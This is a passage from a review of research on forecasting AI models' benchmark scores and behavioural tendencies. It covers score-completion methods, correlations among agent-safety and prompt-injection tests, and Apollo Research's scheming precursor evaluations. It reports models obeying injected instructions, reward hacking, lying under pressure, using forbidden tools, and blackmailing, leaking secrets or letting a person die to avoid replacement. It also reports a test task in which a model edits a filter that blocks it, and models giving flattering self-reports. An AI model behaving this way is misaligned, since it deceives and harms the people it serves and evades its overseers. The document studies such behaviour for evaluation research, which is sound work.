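A company may not have access to a model's answers to individual questions, but it can usually find some of the model's benchmark scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos ask whether a few of those scores are enough to predict the others. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers don't test every model on every benchmark, so only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They then built a method called BenchPress to predict the missing scores.

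They describe the table as approximately *rank 2*. In a table of exactly rank 2, each model has two numbers, each benchmark has two weights, and

score = first weight × first number + second weight × second number

A model's two numbers are enough to calculate its score on any benchmark whose weights are known. The first number in the real table is close to general capability. It has a positive weight on all 133 benchmarks, and the newest leading models have the highest values. The second number reflects a model's specialities, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

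Zeng and Papailiopoulos have two reasons for choosing two numbers. First, when they hid some of the scores and tried to recover them, a method with two factors made smaller errors than methods with more or fewer. Second, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. The small size of those parts weakens the second reason. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models allow at most five factors, so it isn't surprising that the best two explain most of the variation.

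BenchPress is close to item response theory. It converts each percentage score *s* to log(s/(100 − s)), which undoes the σ function. It then models the converted score as the sum of an overall average, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction with two factors. The first three terms correspond to ability and difficulty. The correction allows for a model being better at some kinds of benchmark than others, which the basic formula can't do.

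The method's errors depend on which scores it has to work with. All of these figures are medians, so half the errors were larger.

| Scores available for the model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| A random half of its known scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen for accuracy | 3.93 |
| Five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 |
| Five scores, for a model newer than all the training data | 4.83 |

The five benchmarks chosen for accuracy test graduate-level science, very hard expert questions, competitive programming, general knowledge and abstract puzzles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them using the same table, so the 3.93 may make the result look slightly better than it is. The last row, which covers 27 models, is the best guide for a buyer because the researchers used only data from before each model's release.

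An error of 4.8 points is larger than the 1 to 3 points by which random sampling can change a score, and close to the effect of changing the testing software, which can exceed 5 points. It is also large compared with the gap between many competing products. The completed table ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly only when Zeng and Papailiopoulos allowed a five-point margin.

A direct test needs few questions to match these forecasts. When a model's true success rate is near 50%, a random sample of *n* questions from a benchmark has a median error of about 0.34/√n, or 4.6 points when *n* is 54. The homework company could therefore learn as much about its algebra course from some 50 well-chosen questions as it would learn about a typical benchmark from BenchPress. Methods that forecast from about 100 test instances also depend on small samples being informative. BenchPress is more useful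 when each question takes a long time to run, such as a coding task that takes an agent hours.

BenchPress is less reliable for models and benchmarks with few known scores. It also does worse when the table contains no similar models or related benchmarks, or when its data come mainly from older models. Predictions for an unusual model from a new developer are therefore risky, especially on a new kind of test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add a 90% interval and an estimate of trustworthiness to each prediction, so users can see when to run the test instead.

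The published scores may also be unrepresentative, because developers supply most of them and choose which to announce. BenchPress measured its errors by hiding published scores and predicting them. If developers are more likely to withhold surprisingly bad results, the errors for the empty cells will be larger than those in the table above.

Even so, BenchPress is good evidence that general capability is a useful trait. A model that does well on some hard benchmarks tends to do well on most others, and its own deviations are modest. This fits with ImageNet, where new photographs lowered every system's score but left the ranking intact. There is less reason to expect the same of conduct, since safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. (In this table, a safety benchmark is among the five with the smallest weight on general capability.)

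### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More ability never makes a correct answer less likely, and the σ formula reflects that. Propensities don't work this way. A homework helper that gives way too readily will abandon correct answers, but one that never gives way will also defend its mistakes when a pupil has spotted them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore gave each question two limits and assumed that a model succeeds when its tendency lies between them:

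P = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l is the lower limit and b_u is the upper limit. The first σ is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. The factor A scales the result so the probability reaches 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, so the probability stays close to 0.5 at the limits. If a question has no upper limit, the formula becomes ordinary item response theory.

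Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. They put the acceptable band of risk aversion at −3 to 1. If the parameter *a* starts at 2, their correction raises it to 2.65. A model with a risk aversion of −1 is then certain to choose well, and one at 0 does so 94% of the time. The probability falls to about 50% at 1 and to 7% at 2, because a model that risk-averse usually takes the certain $10.

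They tested risk aversion, introversion, *ultracrepidarianism* (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about) and, as an artificial case, a preference for red over blue. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 easy three-option questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 rated the limits of each question. The twelve models came from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), plus GPT-4o and o1.

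Each model answered the questions under seven instructions, which ranged from an extreme bias in one direction (−3) to an extreme bias in the other (+3), and once with no instruction. The researchers then found the value of θ that made the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured level was at least 0.9. The exception was introversion, for which only four models reached 0.9 and Nemotron's correlation was 0.12.

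As with the steering experiments, success with induced tendencies doesn't show that the method can tell ordinary products apart. Without instructions, the models' scores for ultracrepidarianism ranged from −0.71 to 0.64, much narrower than the −3 to +3 range used in the instructions. But some uninstructed models stood out on other scales. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which means it was extremely willing to gamble.

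### What tendencies add to a forecast

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. The first test used 360 questions, each with a passage. Half of the passages contained the answer, and for the other half, the correct response was that the question was unanswerable. Ten models answered under instructions to be overcautious (level −2), neutral (level 0) or overconfident (level +2).

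For each model and instruction, a random forest learned to predict which questions the model would get right. With only the 18 demand ratings from Zhou and colleagues as inputs, the AUROC averaged between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding each question's rating for ultracrepidarianism raised it by just under 0.02. An increase of 0.02 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranks them in the correct order about two more times in every hundred. Adding ratings for the other three propensities made little further difference on average.

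The predictor used the ratings of the questions but not the model's measured tendency, and it learned from the same model's answers to other questions in the same set of 360. It therefore predicted from the model's record on that task class, with a better description of each question. The result doesn't show that a score from the 250 easy questions would predict how the model handles unanswerable ones, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a claim of that kind.

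The second test came closer to a real forecast. It used six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions and a civil service examination, none designed to measure propensities. The researchers trained the predictor on five of the benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each had been left out once. Adding ratings for three of the propensities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.019 and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. When the predictor was tested on new questions from benchmarks it had trained on, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

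Like demand ratings, propensity ratings therefore help most when the task is new, but the evidence is thin. The statistical test treats the 12 models as separate cases, although they all answered the same questions. The study also used only six benchmarks, one at a time, as the unfamiliar one, so one or two of them could account for most of the gain. The outcome it predicted was the number of correct answers, for which ability matters most. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social situations, but they haven't tested this.

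The first test is hard to apply to deployed models mainly because its models were told how to behave. A model told to be overconfident will be overconfident on both the questionnaire-like items and the passages because it is following the same instruction. The homework company wants to know whether a tendency that came from training, not from instructions, carries over from one task to another. To find out, researchers would have to measure θ in many models as sold, use it to predict their behavior on a separate task, and compare those predictions with ones from a small work-sample test.

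### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026 a partly overlapping team released materials that could support such a study. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities. These include risk aversion and impatience, needs such as the need for power, the Big Five traits, social tendencies such as altruism and Machiavellianism, and ten human values. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, which are set in areas such as financial advice and cybersecurity where an unsupervised decision could do serious harm.

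Each question has three options. One serves the stated goal, another gives in to the bias, and the third is wrong for an unrelated reason. For each question, GPT-4o recorded the range of tendency levels at which a model should choose the first option. GPT-5.1 then gave its own range without seeing GPT-4o's. The two ranges were identical for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level of each other for 83.2%. Only six ranges occur in the battery, so a rater who picked among them at random would match exactly on about 17% of the questions and come within one level on about 44%.

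So the ratings are informative but imprecise. An error of one level is larger than the difference between many of the uninstructed models in the earlier study. Errors on individual questions can average out over the roughly 300 questions for each propensity, but not if GPT-5.1 consistently applies a scale differently from GPT-4o.

A tendency can be too strong or too weak, but each question in the battery penalises only one of these, because every range extends to one end of the scale. Combining the two types of question can still locate a model between the extremes.

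Romero and colleagues have so far checked only the questions, and haven't used the battery to measure any model's propensities or predict its behaviour. The battery has no scale for sycophancy. Agreeableness, conformity and the need for affiliation sound related, but before using one of them, the homework company would have to show that it predicts how often a model gives way to pupils.

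## Correlation studies: can one safety test stand in for another?

Researchers can check whether safety is one broad trait by giving the same models several safety tests and correlating the scores. If it were, models would rank in much the same order on any good test, and a buyer could use whichever score a developer had published. So far, the scores have agreed well when the tests measure nearly the same behaviour and poorly when they don't.

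### Safety scores that track capability

Two safety tests can agree simply because more capable models score higher on both, as they often do on tests of honesty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then correlated these capability scores with the models' safety scores, which were set up so that higher always meant safer.

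The correlation with general capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so these two safety tests were in effect extra capability tests. A developer could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

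Scores on tests of conduct, by contrast, correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, meaning that more capable models tended to defer more to users, and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harm in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge measure capability and tests of propensity often don't, but they warn against assuming this about any test without measuring its correlation with capability.

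The correlations between ETHICS and sycophancy scores are strong enough to imply that the two tests ranked models in partly opposite orders. A homework company that chose a model in 2024 for its high ETHICS score would have tended to get a more sycophantic one.

### Twelve models on four tests

Newer studies test *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four tests. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and checks whether it breaks rules to reach it.

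Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the tests rank the models identically. Four random rankings would score 0.25 on average. The tests scored 0.10 across the 11 models with complete data. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

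The exact value of W isn't reliable, because ten of the twelve models tied on InjecAgent by following none of its 50 injections. If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below the average for random rankings.

More strangely, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed none of the injections in one injection test, InjecAgent, but all 250 in the other, AgentDojo. Li and colleagues explain that very capable agents follow every instruction, including injected ones, but that doesn't explain why the same models obeyed none in InjecAgent. They also note that the models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, but a fault in the set-up that affected all four would produce the same agreement. Until someone repeats the AgentDojo runs, they are weak evidence that resistance to injection varies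 so much between tests.

### The July 2026 audit

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended this comparison to more models, all released in 2024 and 2025. They used the official code to run AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test a model's own conduct. They also added R-Judge, which shows a model records of what other agents did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three tests.

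The table shows five of those models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model labeled harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

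Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge score of the 18 models. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

Too few questions can't easily explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues split each test's questions in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.96 for the full test. In terms of the five-part split, sampling noise was small and the models' own deviations from one kind of test to another were large. (They ran each model only once per test, so they couldn't measure how much a complete rerun would change the scores.)

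A test's scoring method also matters. R-Judge's official score is F1, which gives credit for catching unsafe records but no direct credit for recognising harmless ones. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Across 18 models, the audit found a correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm. An early version, with only the first seven models, had found −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harm. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated scores would produce. The +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models moves it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

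### Taking knowledge out of a correlation

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the safety scores predicted three outcomes outside the four benchmarks. The first was a model's success at 40 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. The second was how often it avoided blackmailing people and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The third was how well it resisted *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The forbidden requests used for this came from a test called StrongREJECT.

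A model's knowledge could affect both its safety score and its outcome, so the researchers used *partial correlation* to remove that influence. They ranked the models by their average score on a general knowledge test and a graduate-level science test. They used that ranking to predict each model's rank on the safety test and, separately, its rank on the outcome, then correlated the errors of the two predictions. A positive result means that models that are safer than predicted also tend to do better on the outcome than predicted.

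In its simplest form, with *s* for safety, *o* for outcome and *k* for knowledge, the calculation is

partial correlation = (r_so − r_sk × r_ok) / √((1 − r_sk²)(1 − r_ok²))

Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.5 with task success, and knowledge correlates at 0.7 with both. Controlling for knowledge, the partial correlation between the safety score and task success is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so knowledge accounts for nearly all of the apparent link.

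The table gives the audit's partial correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets. Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole developers, because models from the same developer tend to be similar.

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
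| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

Knowledge alone had a correlation of 0.60 with task success. Wang and colleagues detected no link between any of the safety scores and task success after controlling for knowledge, but there may still be one. The interval for AgentHarm includes a strong trade-off, no link and a modest positive link. With 18 models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for a study like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.4, close to the figure for structured interviews in hiring, the study would miss it about two times in three.

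Safety tests aren't meant to predict how well a model handles tasks like refunds, so a lack of correlation with task success wouldn't count against them. Blackmail and leaking are a fairer test of a general safety trait. The correlation estimates for those behaviors are all positive but too uncertain to interpret.

### Two tests of harmful compliance

The only clear correlation is between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks as measured by StrongREJECT, at 0.72. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the results among models, a correlation this strong appeared only about once in 2,000 tries. AgentHarm uses multi-step tasks with tools and StrongREJECT uses chat requests, but both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. As in Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes, prediction worked when the predictor and the outcome concerned the same kind of act.

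The strength of the link is uncertain. OpenAI models graded both tests and may share some errors. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have dropped to 0.46 and its interval would have included zero. The link is still the best evidence in the audit that one safety score can stand in for another, but it doesn't support using AgentHarm as a measure of safety in general, because AgentHarm's estimated correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

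### A failed early-warning test

Evaluators sometimes have to use one test in place of another because the behaviour they worry about hasn't appeared yet. They then test for a *precursor*, an ability that a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. If the precursor test works, a low score means the model is still some way from being able to do it. AI companies' safety policies often rely on such tests to decide when to take precautions.

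Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks in hindsight how well a set of these tests predicted *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo had built tests of two precursors, a model's ability to reason about itself and its ability to keep track of what others know. In one task, the model had to send an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word, and edit the filter. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test.

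Apollo looked for thresholds on precursor scores below which a model's scheming score would stay under some limit. For example, one threshold would be that no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming. The thresholds that held were often almost trivial, such as ones that ruled out only scheming scores above 0.85. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy precursor tasks were somewhat useful for predicting scheming, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo thinks this is because the hard tasks depended on a single unusual insight, such as suspecting a filter, which even very capable models often missed.

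The two sets of tests also measured different mixtures of capability and propensity. Precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with general capability, and scheming scores at 0.41. If general capability were all that the two had in common, they would correlate at about 0.82 × 0.41 = 0.34, and precursor scores would explain only 11% of the variation in scheming scores. A test of what a model can do probably doesn't predict very well whether it will choose to scheme.

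Apollo Research recommends measuring the property of interest directly wherever possible, and trying to build such a test before settling for a precursor, which amounts to preferring a work sample. Apollo calls its document a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and advises against drawing broad conclusions from it. The comparison also makes the precursors look more useful than they would be in practice, because evaluators working in advance wouldn't know which scheming tests were the most predictable.

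### New tasks of the same kinds

Agreement is much higher when the new tasks are of the same kinds as the old ones. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 team tasks. In each task, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or going quiet after an upset. The tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, and a model's score counts only tasks it can solve alone. They published 160 tasks and kept 80 private, with the same balance of the eight aspects in both sets.

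The private tasks ranked the models in almost the same order as the public ones, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. This slightly overstates the agreement, because six of the 24 entries are reruns of the same models with more reasoning, and the overall scores range from 19 to 82, which makes most pairs easy to order.

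The result supports using one broad average to predict another, but the average can mislead about a single aspect of teamwork. In the conflict tasks, a teammate demands a worse deal for the team and threatens to walk away. Scores on these tasks correlated negatively with scores on all seven other aspects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71 overall but only 8 on conflict, because it gave in 90% of the time. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the best conflict score, 53, but ranked second from last overall with 31.

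The other seven aspects, which include resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, correlated with one another at 0.59 or more. That is better evidence for a broad tendency than the agent-safety tests provide. But general capability may explain much of this correlation. The overall score excludes tasks that a model can't solve alone, yet it still correlated at 0.92 with a public capability index. Wu and colleagues say they still have to test whether the score predicts a model's contribution to other team tasks beyond what its capability would predict.

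### Ranking models and forecasting rates

The teammate benchmark also shows why it is easier to rank models than to forecast one model's success rate. Wu and colleagues based some tasks on real records, such as accident reports, and adapted others from existing benchmarks and datasets. The adapted tasks were harder by an average of 10.4 points, but the models ranked almost identically on both kinds (τ = 0.93). As with ImageNet's new photographs, the extra difficulty affected most models similarly. However, using a model's success rate on one kind of task to forecast its rate on the other would typically have produced an error of about 10 points.

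Individual models' scores differed even between the public and private tasks, which were about equally difficult. The average gap was 2.7 points, but Gemini 4 Argon fell from 78.7 to 72.7 and Mistral Large 4 rose from 43.2 to 49.2. Errors of this size don't affect the order of two models 30 points apart.

When two models are close competitors, a buyer could predict each one's score to within a few points and still not know which is better. Gemini 4 Argon led GPT-6 Astra by 1.8 points on the public tasks but trailed it by 3.1 on the private ones. Both leads are within the margin of error, which is about four points for the public scores and six for the private ones, so neither is strong evidence that one model is better.

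A single outcome is harder to predict than an average rate. Models got the same verdict on all three attempts in only 80% of the tests, even though the average scores from separate attempts agreed almost perfectly.

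## Forecasts made from a model's own measured behaviour

The homework company may need a forecast for chemistry when its logs show the same model and the same kind of behaviour, but only in disputes about history and geography. Blandfort and Pawar, whose retraining experiment came up at the start, tested how well forecasters can predict behaviour despite gaps like this. They measured 12 model entries on nine behavioural evaluations and compared 15 ways of predicting the results. Six entries were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

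### Conditions, held-out subjects and noise ceilings

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. After each correct answer, a user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers count how often the model changes its answer. Each subject is a *condition* with its own rate of changed answers.

Blandfort and Pawar reserved 23 of the subjects as a *held-out split*. Some forecasters saw the model's rates in the other 34, and the researchers also used those 34 to choose prompts and settings. They wrote down the results they expected, then scored each method once on the 23 held-out subjects.

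The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the held-out conditions, calculated separately for each model. A high score means that the forecaster can predict the subjects in which a model gives way most often, but not necessarily which of two models is more sycophantic.

With 20 questions per subject, luck affects the measured rates, so even a perfect forecaster would expect a correlation below 1. That expected correlation is the *noise ceiling*. Suppose a model's true rates average 30% and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. Asking 20 questions per subject adds noise with a standard deviation of also about 10 points. Half the variance in the measured rates is then real, so their reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. A forecast with a correlation of 0.35 would reach about half the ceiling.

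Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate a ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation. They dropped combinations with a reliability below 0.5, because a low score on those could simply have reflected how little there was to predict.

### What each forecaster knew

The table shows the average correlation for six of the fifteen methods.

| Forecast | Information used | Mean correlation |
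|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Fresh tests | The model's behaviour in generated look-alike scenarios | 0.14 |
| Self-prediction from history | The model's own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Self-prediction from the questions | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Outside analyst | The same history of the model's rates | 0.28 |
| Other models' average | Other models' rates in the same conditions | 0.53 |

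Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, predicted models from their histories better than they predicted themselves, by about 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). It may just be better than the smaller models at reading such records. To check whether the six smaller models had special insight into their own records, Blandfort and Pawar had each of them read the histories of all six. The models predicted equally well from their own history (0.24) and from another model's (0.25), so they had no such insight.

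Much of the analyst's accuracy came from Claude Sonnet 4's existing knowledge of roughly where AI assistants tend to misbehave, rather than from the record. On the conditions used for tuning, adding the record raised the analyst's correlation by only 0.08 over giving it just the model's name and the situation.

The models' self-predictions also seem to rest on general ideas about AI assistants. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.24 when they asked about the model itself. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, the rates models reported for themselves from a general description were 15 points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents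 in general. Frontier models' self-reports weren't detectably more accurate than the smaller models'.

Training can teach a model to predict its next response without teaching it how it usually behaves. After Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B on 30,000 examples of its own responses, it correctly predicted features of a single response 74% of the time, up from 46%. The correlation between its self-reported rates and its actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

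Other models' average was the best predictor by a wide margin, but it had the advantage of including data on the subject being predicted. Its prediction of how often GPT-5.5 gives way on chemistry was based on other models' chemistry rates, while the analyst had only GPT-5.5's rates in other subjects. For these evaluations, other models' results on the same task were better evidence than the same model's results on different tasks. A company with no chemistry logs could reasonably look up which subjects cause trouble for models in general.

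That advice is less useful for an unusual model. The correlation with other models' average was 0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, but only 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and 0.35 without it.

### Where models differ most

Other models' average can predict only what models have in common. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation between conditions is peculiar to a model with the formula

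model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the shared pattern explains 56% of the reliable variation, and the model-specific share is 0.44.

A model's own record should be most useful where this share is large, because other models' records then predict its behaviour poorly. The next table orders the evaluations by their approximate share, though the order of sycophancy and lying is arbitrary. In the reward-hacking test, a model can earn more points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. In the two airline tests, a model acts as a customer-service agent, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids.

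| Behaviour | Model-specific share | Self-prediction from history | Analyst with the same history | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | between 0.10 and 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | between 0.10 and 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Using forbidden tools under pressure | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
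| Airline agent: passing the customer to a human | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.76 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Airline agent: breaking policy | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The last column has to fall as the share rises, because the share is calculated from it. Disappointingly, the record also failed where it should have been most useful. Over the last three rows, the correlation averages zero for models reading their own history and 0.02 for the analyst. The analyst did best on lying, reward hacking and sycophancy, where models behave more alike.

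In the theory's notation, ρ was close to zero when the old and new conditions differed. A model may favour certain loan applicants in a way that other models don't, but that pattern is little help in predicting which applicants it will favour in parole decisions. Variation specific to one model makes other models less useful for predicting it, without making its own behaviour in other conditions more useful.

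The evidence is weakest for the airline agent. Each of its two evaluations had only seven held-out tasks, and the rate for each task came from eight attempts. With seven tasks, two unrelated sets of rates can easily have a correlation as high as 0.7 or as low as −0.7. The share of 0.97 is probably too high as well, because on the tasks used for tuning, other models' average correlated at 0.32 with policy breaking. The result for demographic bias is stronger because it rests on 33 conditions, though only seven of the 12 model entries had rates reliable enough to score.

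### New conditions and repeated ones

The study's main limit is that the history always came from the same evaluation as the forecasts but covered different conditions. For sycophancy, the history covered 34 subjects and the forecasts covered 23 others. For the airline agent, the held-out tasks included requests to change a flight, which the history didn't include. Blandfort and Pawar therefore tested whether a record generalises within a task class, but not whether last term's chemistry disputes predict next term's, which is what a company with good logs usually needs to know.

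The noise ceilings give a rough estimate of how well repeating the measurement would have predicted the results. A reliability of 0.5 means that two measurements of the same conditions would have a correlation of 0.5 if they differed only by chance. Blandfort and Pawar kept only combinations with a reliability of at least 0.5, so repeating the measurement should have predicted about as well as other models' average, or better, and far better than the history of other conditions. This estimate partly reflects how they chose the combinations, and it assumes that neither the model nor its users change between measurements.

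The simplest way to use a record also earns no credit under this scoring. The company could take the model's average rate over its 34 known subjects and predict that rate for every new subject. This forecast would score zero because it doesn't rank the subjects, though it might still be quite accurate about how many pupils will talk the model out of a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar report an average error of 18 points for forecasts based on other models' average, 20 for fresh tests and 25 for self-reports, but they give no such figure for forecasts from history.

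For a similar reason, the researchers had to drop nine combinations in which a model never misbehaved in any held-out condition. GPT-5.5, for example, used no forbidden tools in any of its ten held-out conditions. An analyst who saw no misbehaviour in a model's record and predicted none in these conditions would have been right, but the study cannot give credit for that prediction.

### Fresh tests that only look alike

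A company without chemistry logs might prefer to run a work-sample test. The low correlation for fresh tests (0.14) is only weak evidence against doing so, because those tests were not samples of the real task. GPT-5.5 wrote 25 short scenarios for each condition from a general description, and each model went through every scenario twice. The invented scenarios usually provoked less misbehaviour than the real ones. Showing GPT-5.5 ten of the real test questions did not improve the correlation, which was then 0.11.

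Fresh tests gave the best forecasts on only one evaluation, which the second table leaves out because it provided no history. In its scenarios, an agent can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die to protect its goal or avoid replacement. Results on the look-alike scenarios correlated at 0.56 with the real results, compared with 0.30 for the average of other models.

Oddly, this correlation fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 saw the original prompts. It copied their email inbox format but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. Models let a person die in up to 85% of runs in some versions of the original scenario, yet they behaved well in nearly every copy. When GPT-5.5 had only the description, it reduced the scenario to the decision itself, which mattered more than the inbox.

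The sewing-machine tests that Smith described had the same weakness, since they closely resembled the job but did not predict earnings. A homework company should therefore take its 500 test questions from real disputes where it can. If it uses another model to simulate the pupils, it should check that they push back as hard as real pupils do.

### A hundred answers and other models' results

The theory implies that forecasters should start from other models' behaviour in the new condition and adjust it using the model's own record. Blandfort and Pawar didn't test this combination. They did combine other models' average with self-predictions, but on the tuning conditions this did slightly worse than the average alone (0.56 against 0.61).

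An earlier method combined the two kinds of record to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trained a predictor on the results of older models. Its inputs were a numerical representation of the question's text and a list of which of 100 fixed reference questions the model had answered correctly. An evaluator runs a new model on only those 100 questions, and the predictor can then estimate the model's chance of success on any other question, even if nobody knows the right answer.

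The method was tested on two collections of questions. The first had 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets, with older OpenAI models for training and four versions of GPT-4 as the new models. The second had 4,285 questions, with versions of Claude and Llama as the new models. Using new models from other developers or a later generation makes this a fairly hard test of the method.

On questions like those in training, the method did only slightly worse than a predictor trained on thousands of the new model's own answers. In almost every case, it did at least as well as using only the older models' results or only the 100 answers, so both helped. Using more than about 100 reference questions brought little improvement, and choosing them at random worked as well as more elaborate selection.

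Pacchiardi and colleagues then left whole types of task, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, out of the training data. Predictions generally became much worse, and no method was consistently best. In four of these seven tests, one or both of the single-source predictors outperformed the combination. Even thousands of the new model's answers to other kinds of questions sometimes helped little. On arithmetic, a version with randomly chosen reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4 for at least one model, which is worse than guessing.

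They took this as a sign that language models may be inherently hard to predict, but allowed that better descriptions of the questions might help. Later work supports the second explanation. Predictions based on the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues stayed much more accurate on new benchmarks than predictions based on representations of the questions' wording. But each model needed its own predictor, trained on its answers to a large battery, and this removed the saving that had motivated the 2024 method. BenchPress needs only a few scores for a new model, but it can't predict which questions the model will get wrong.

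### Seen and unseen answers about the same case

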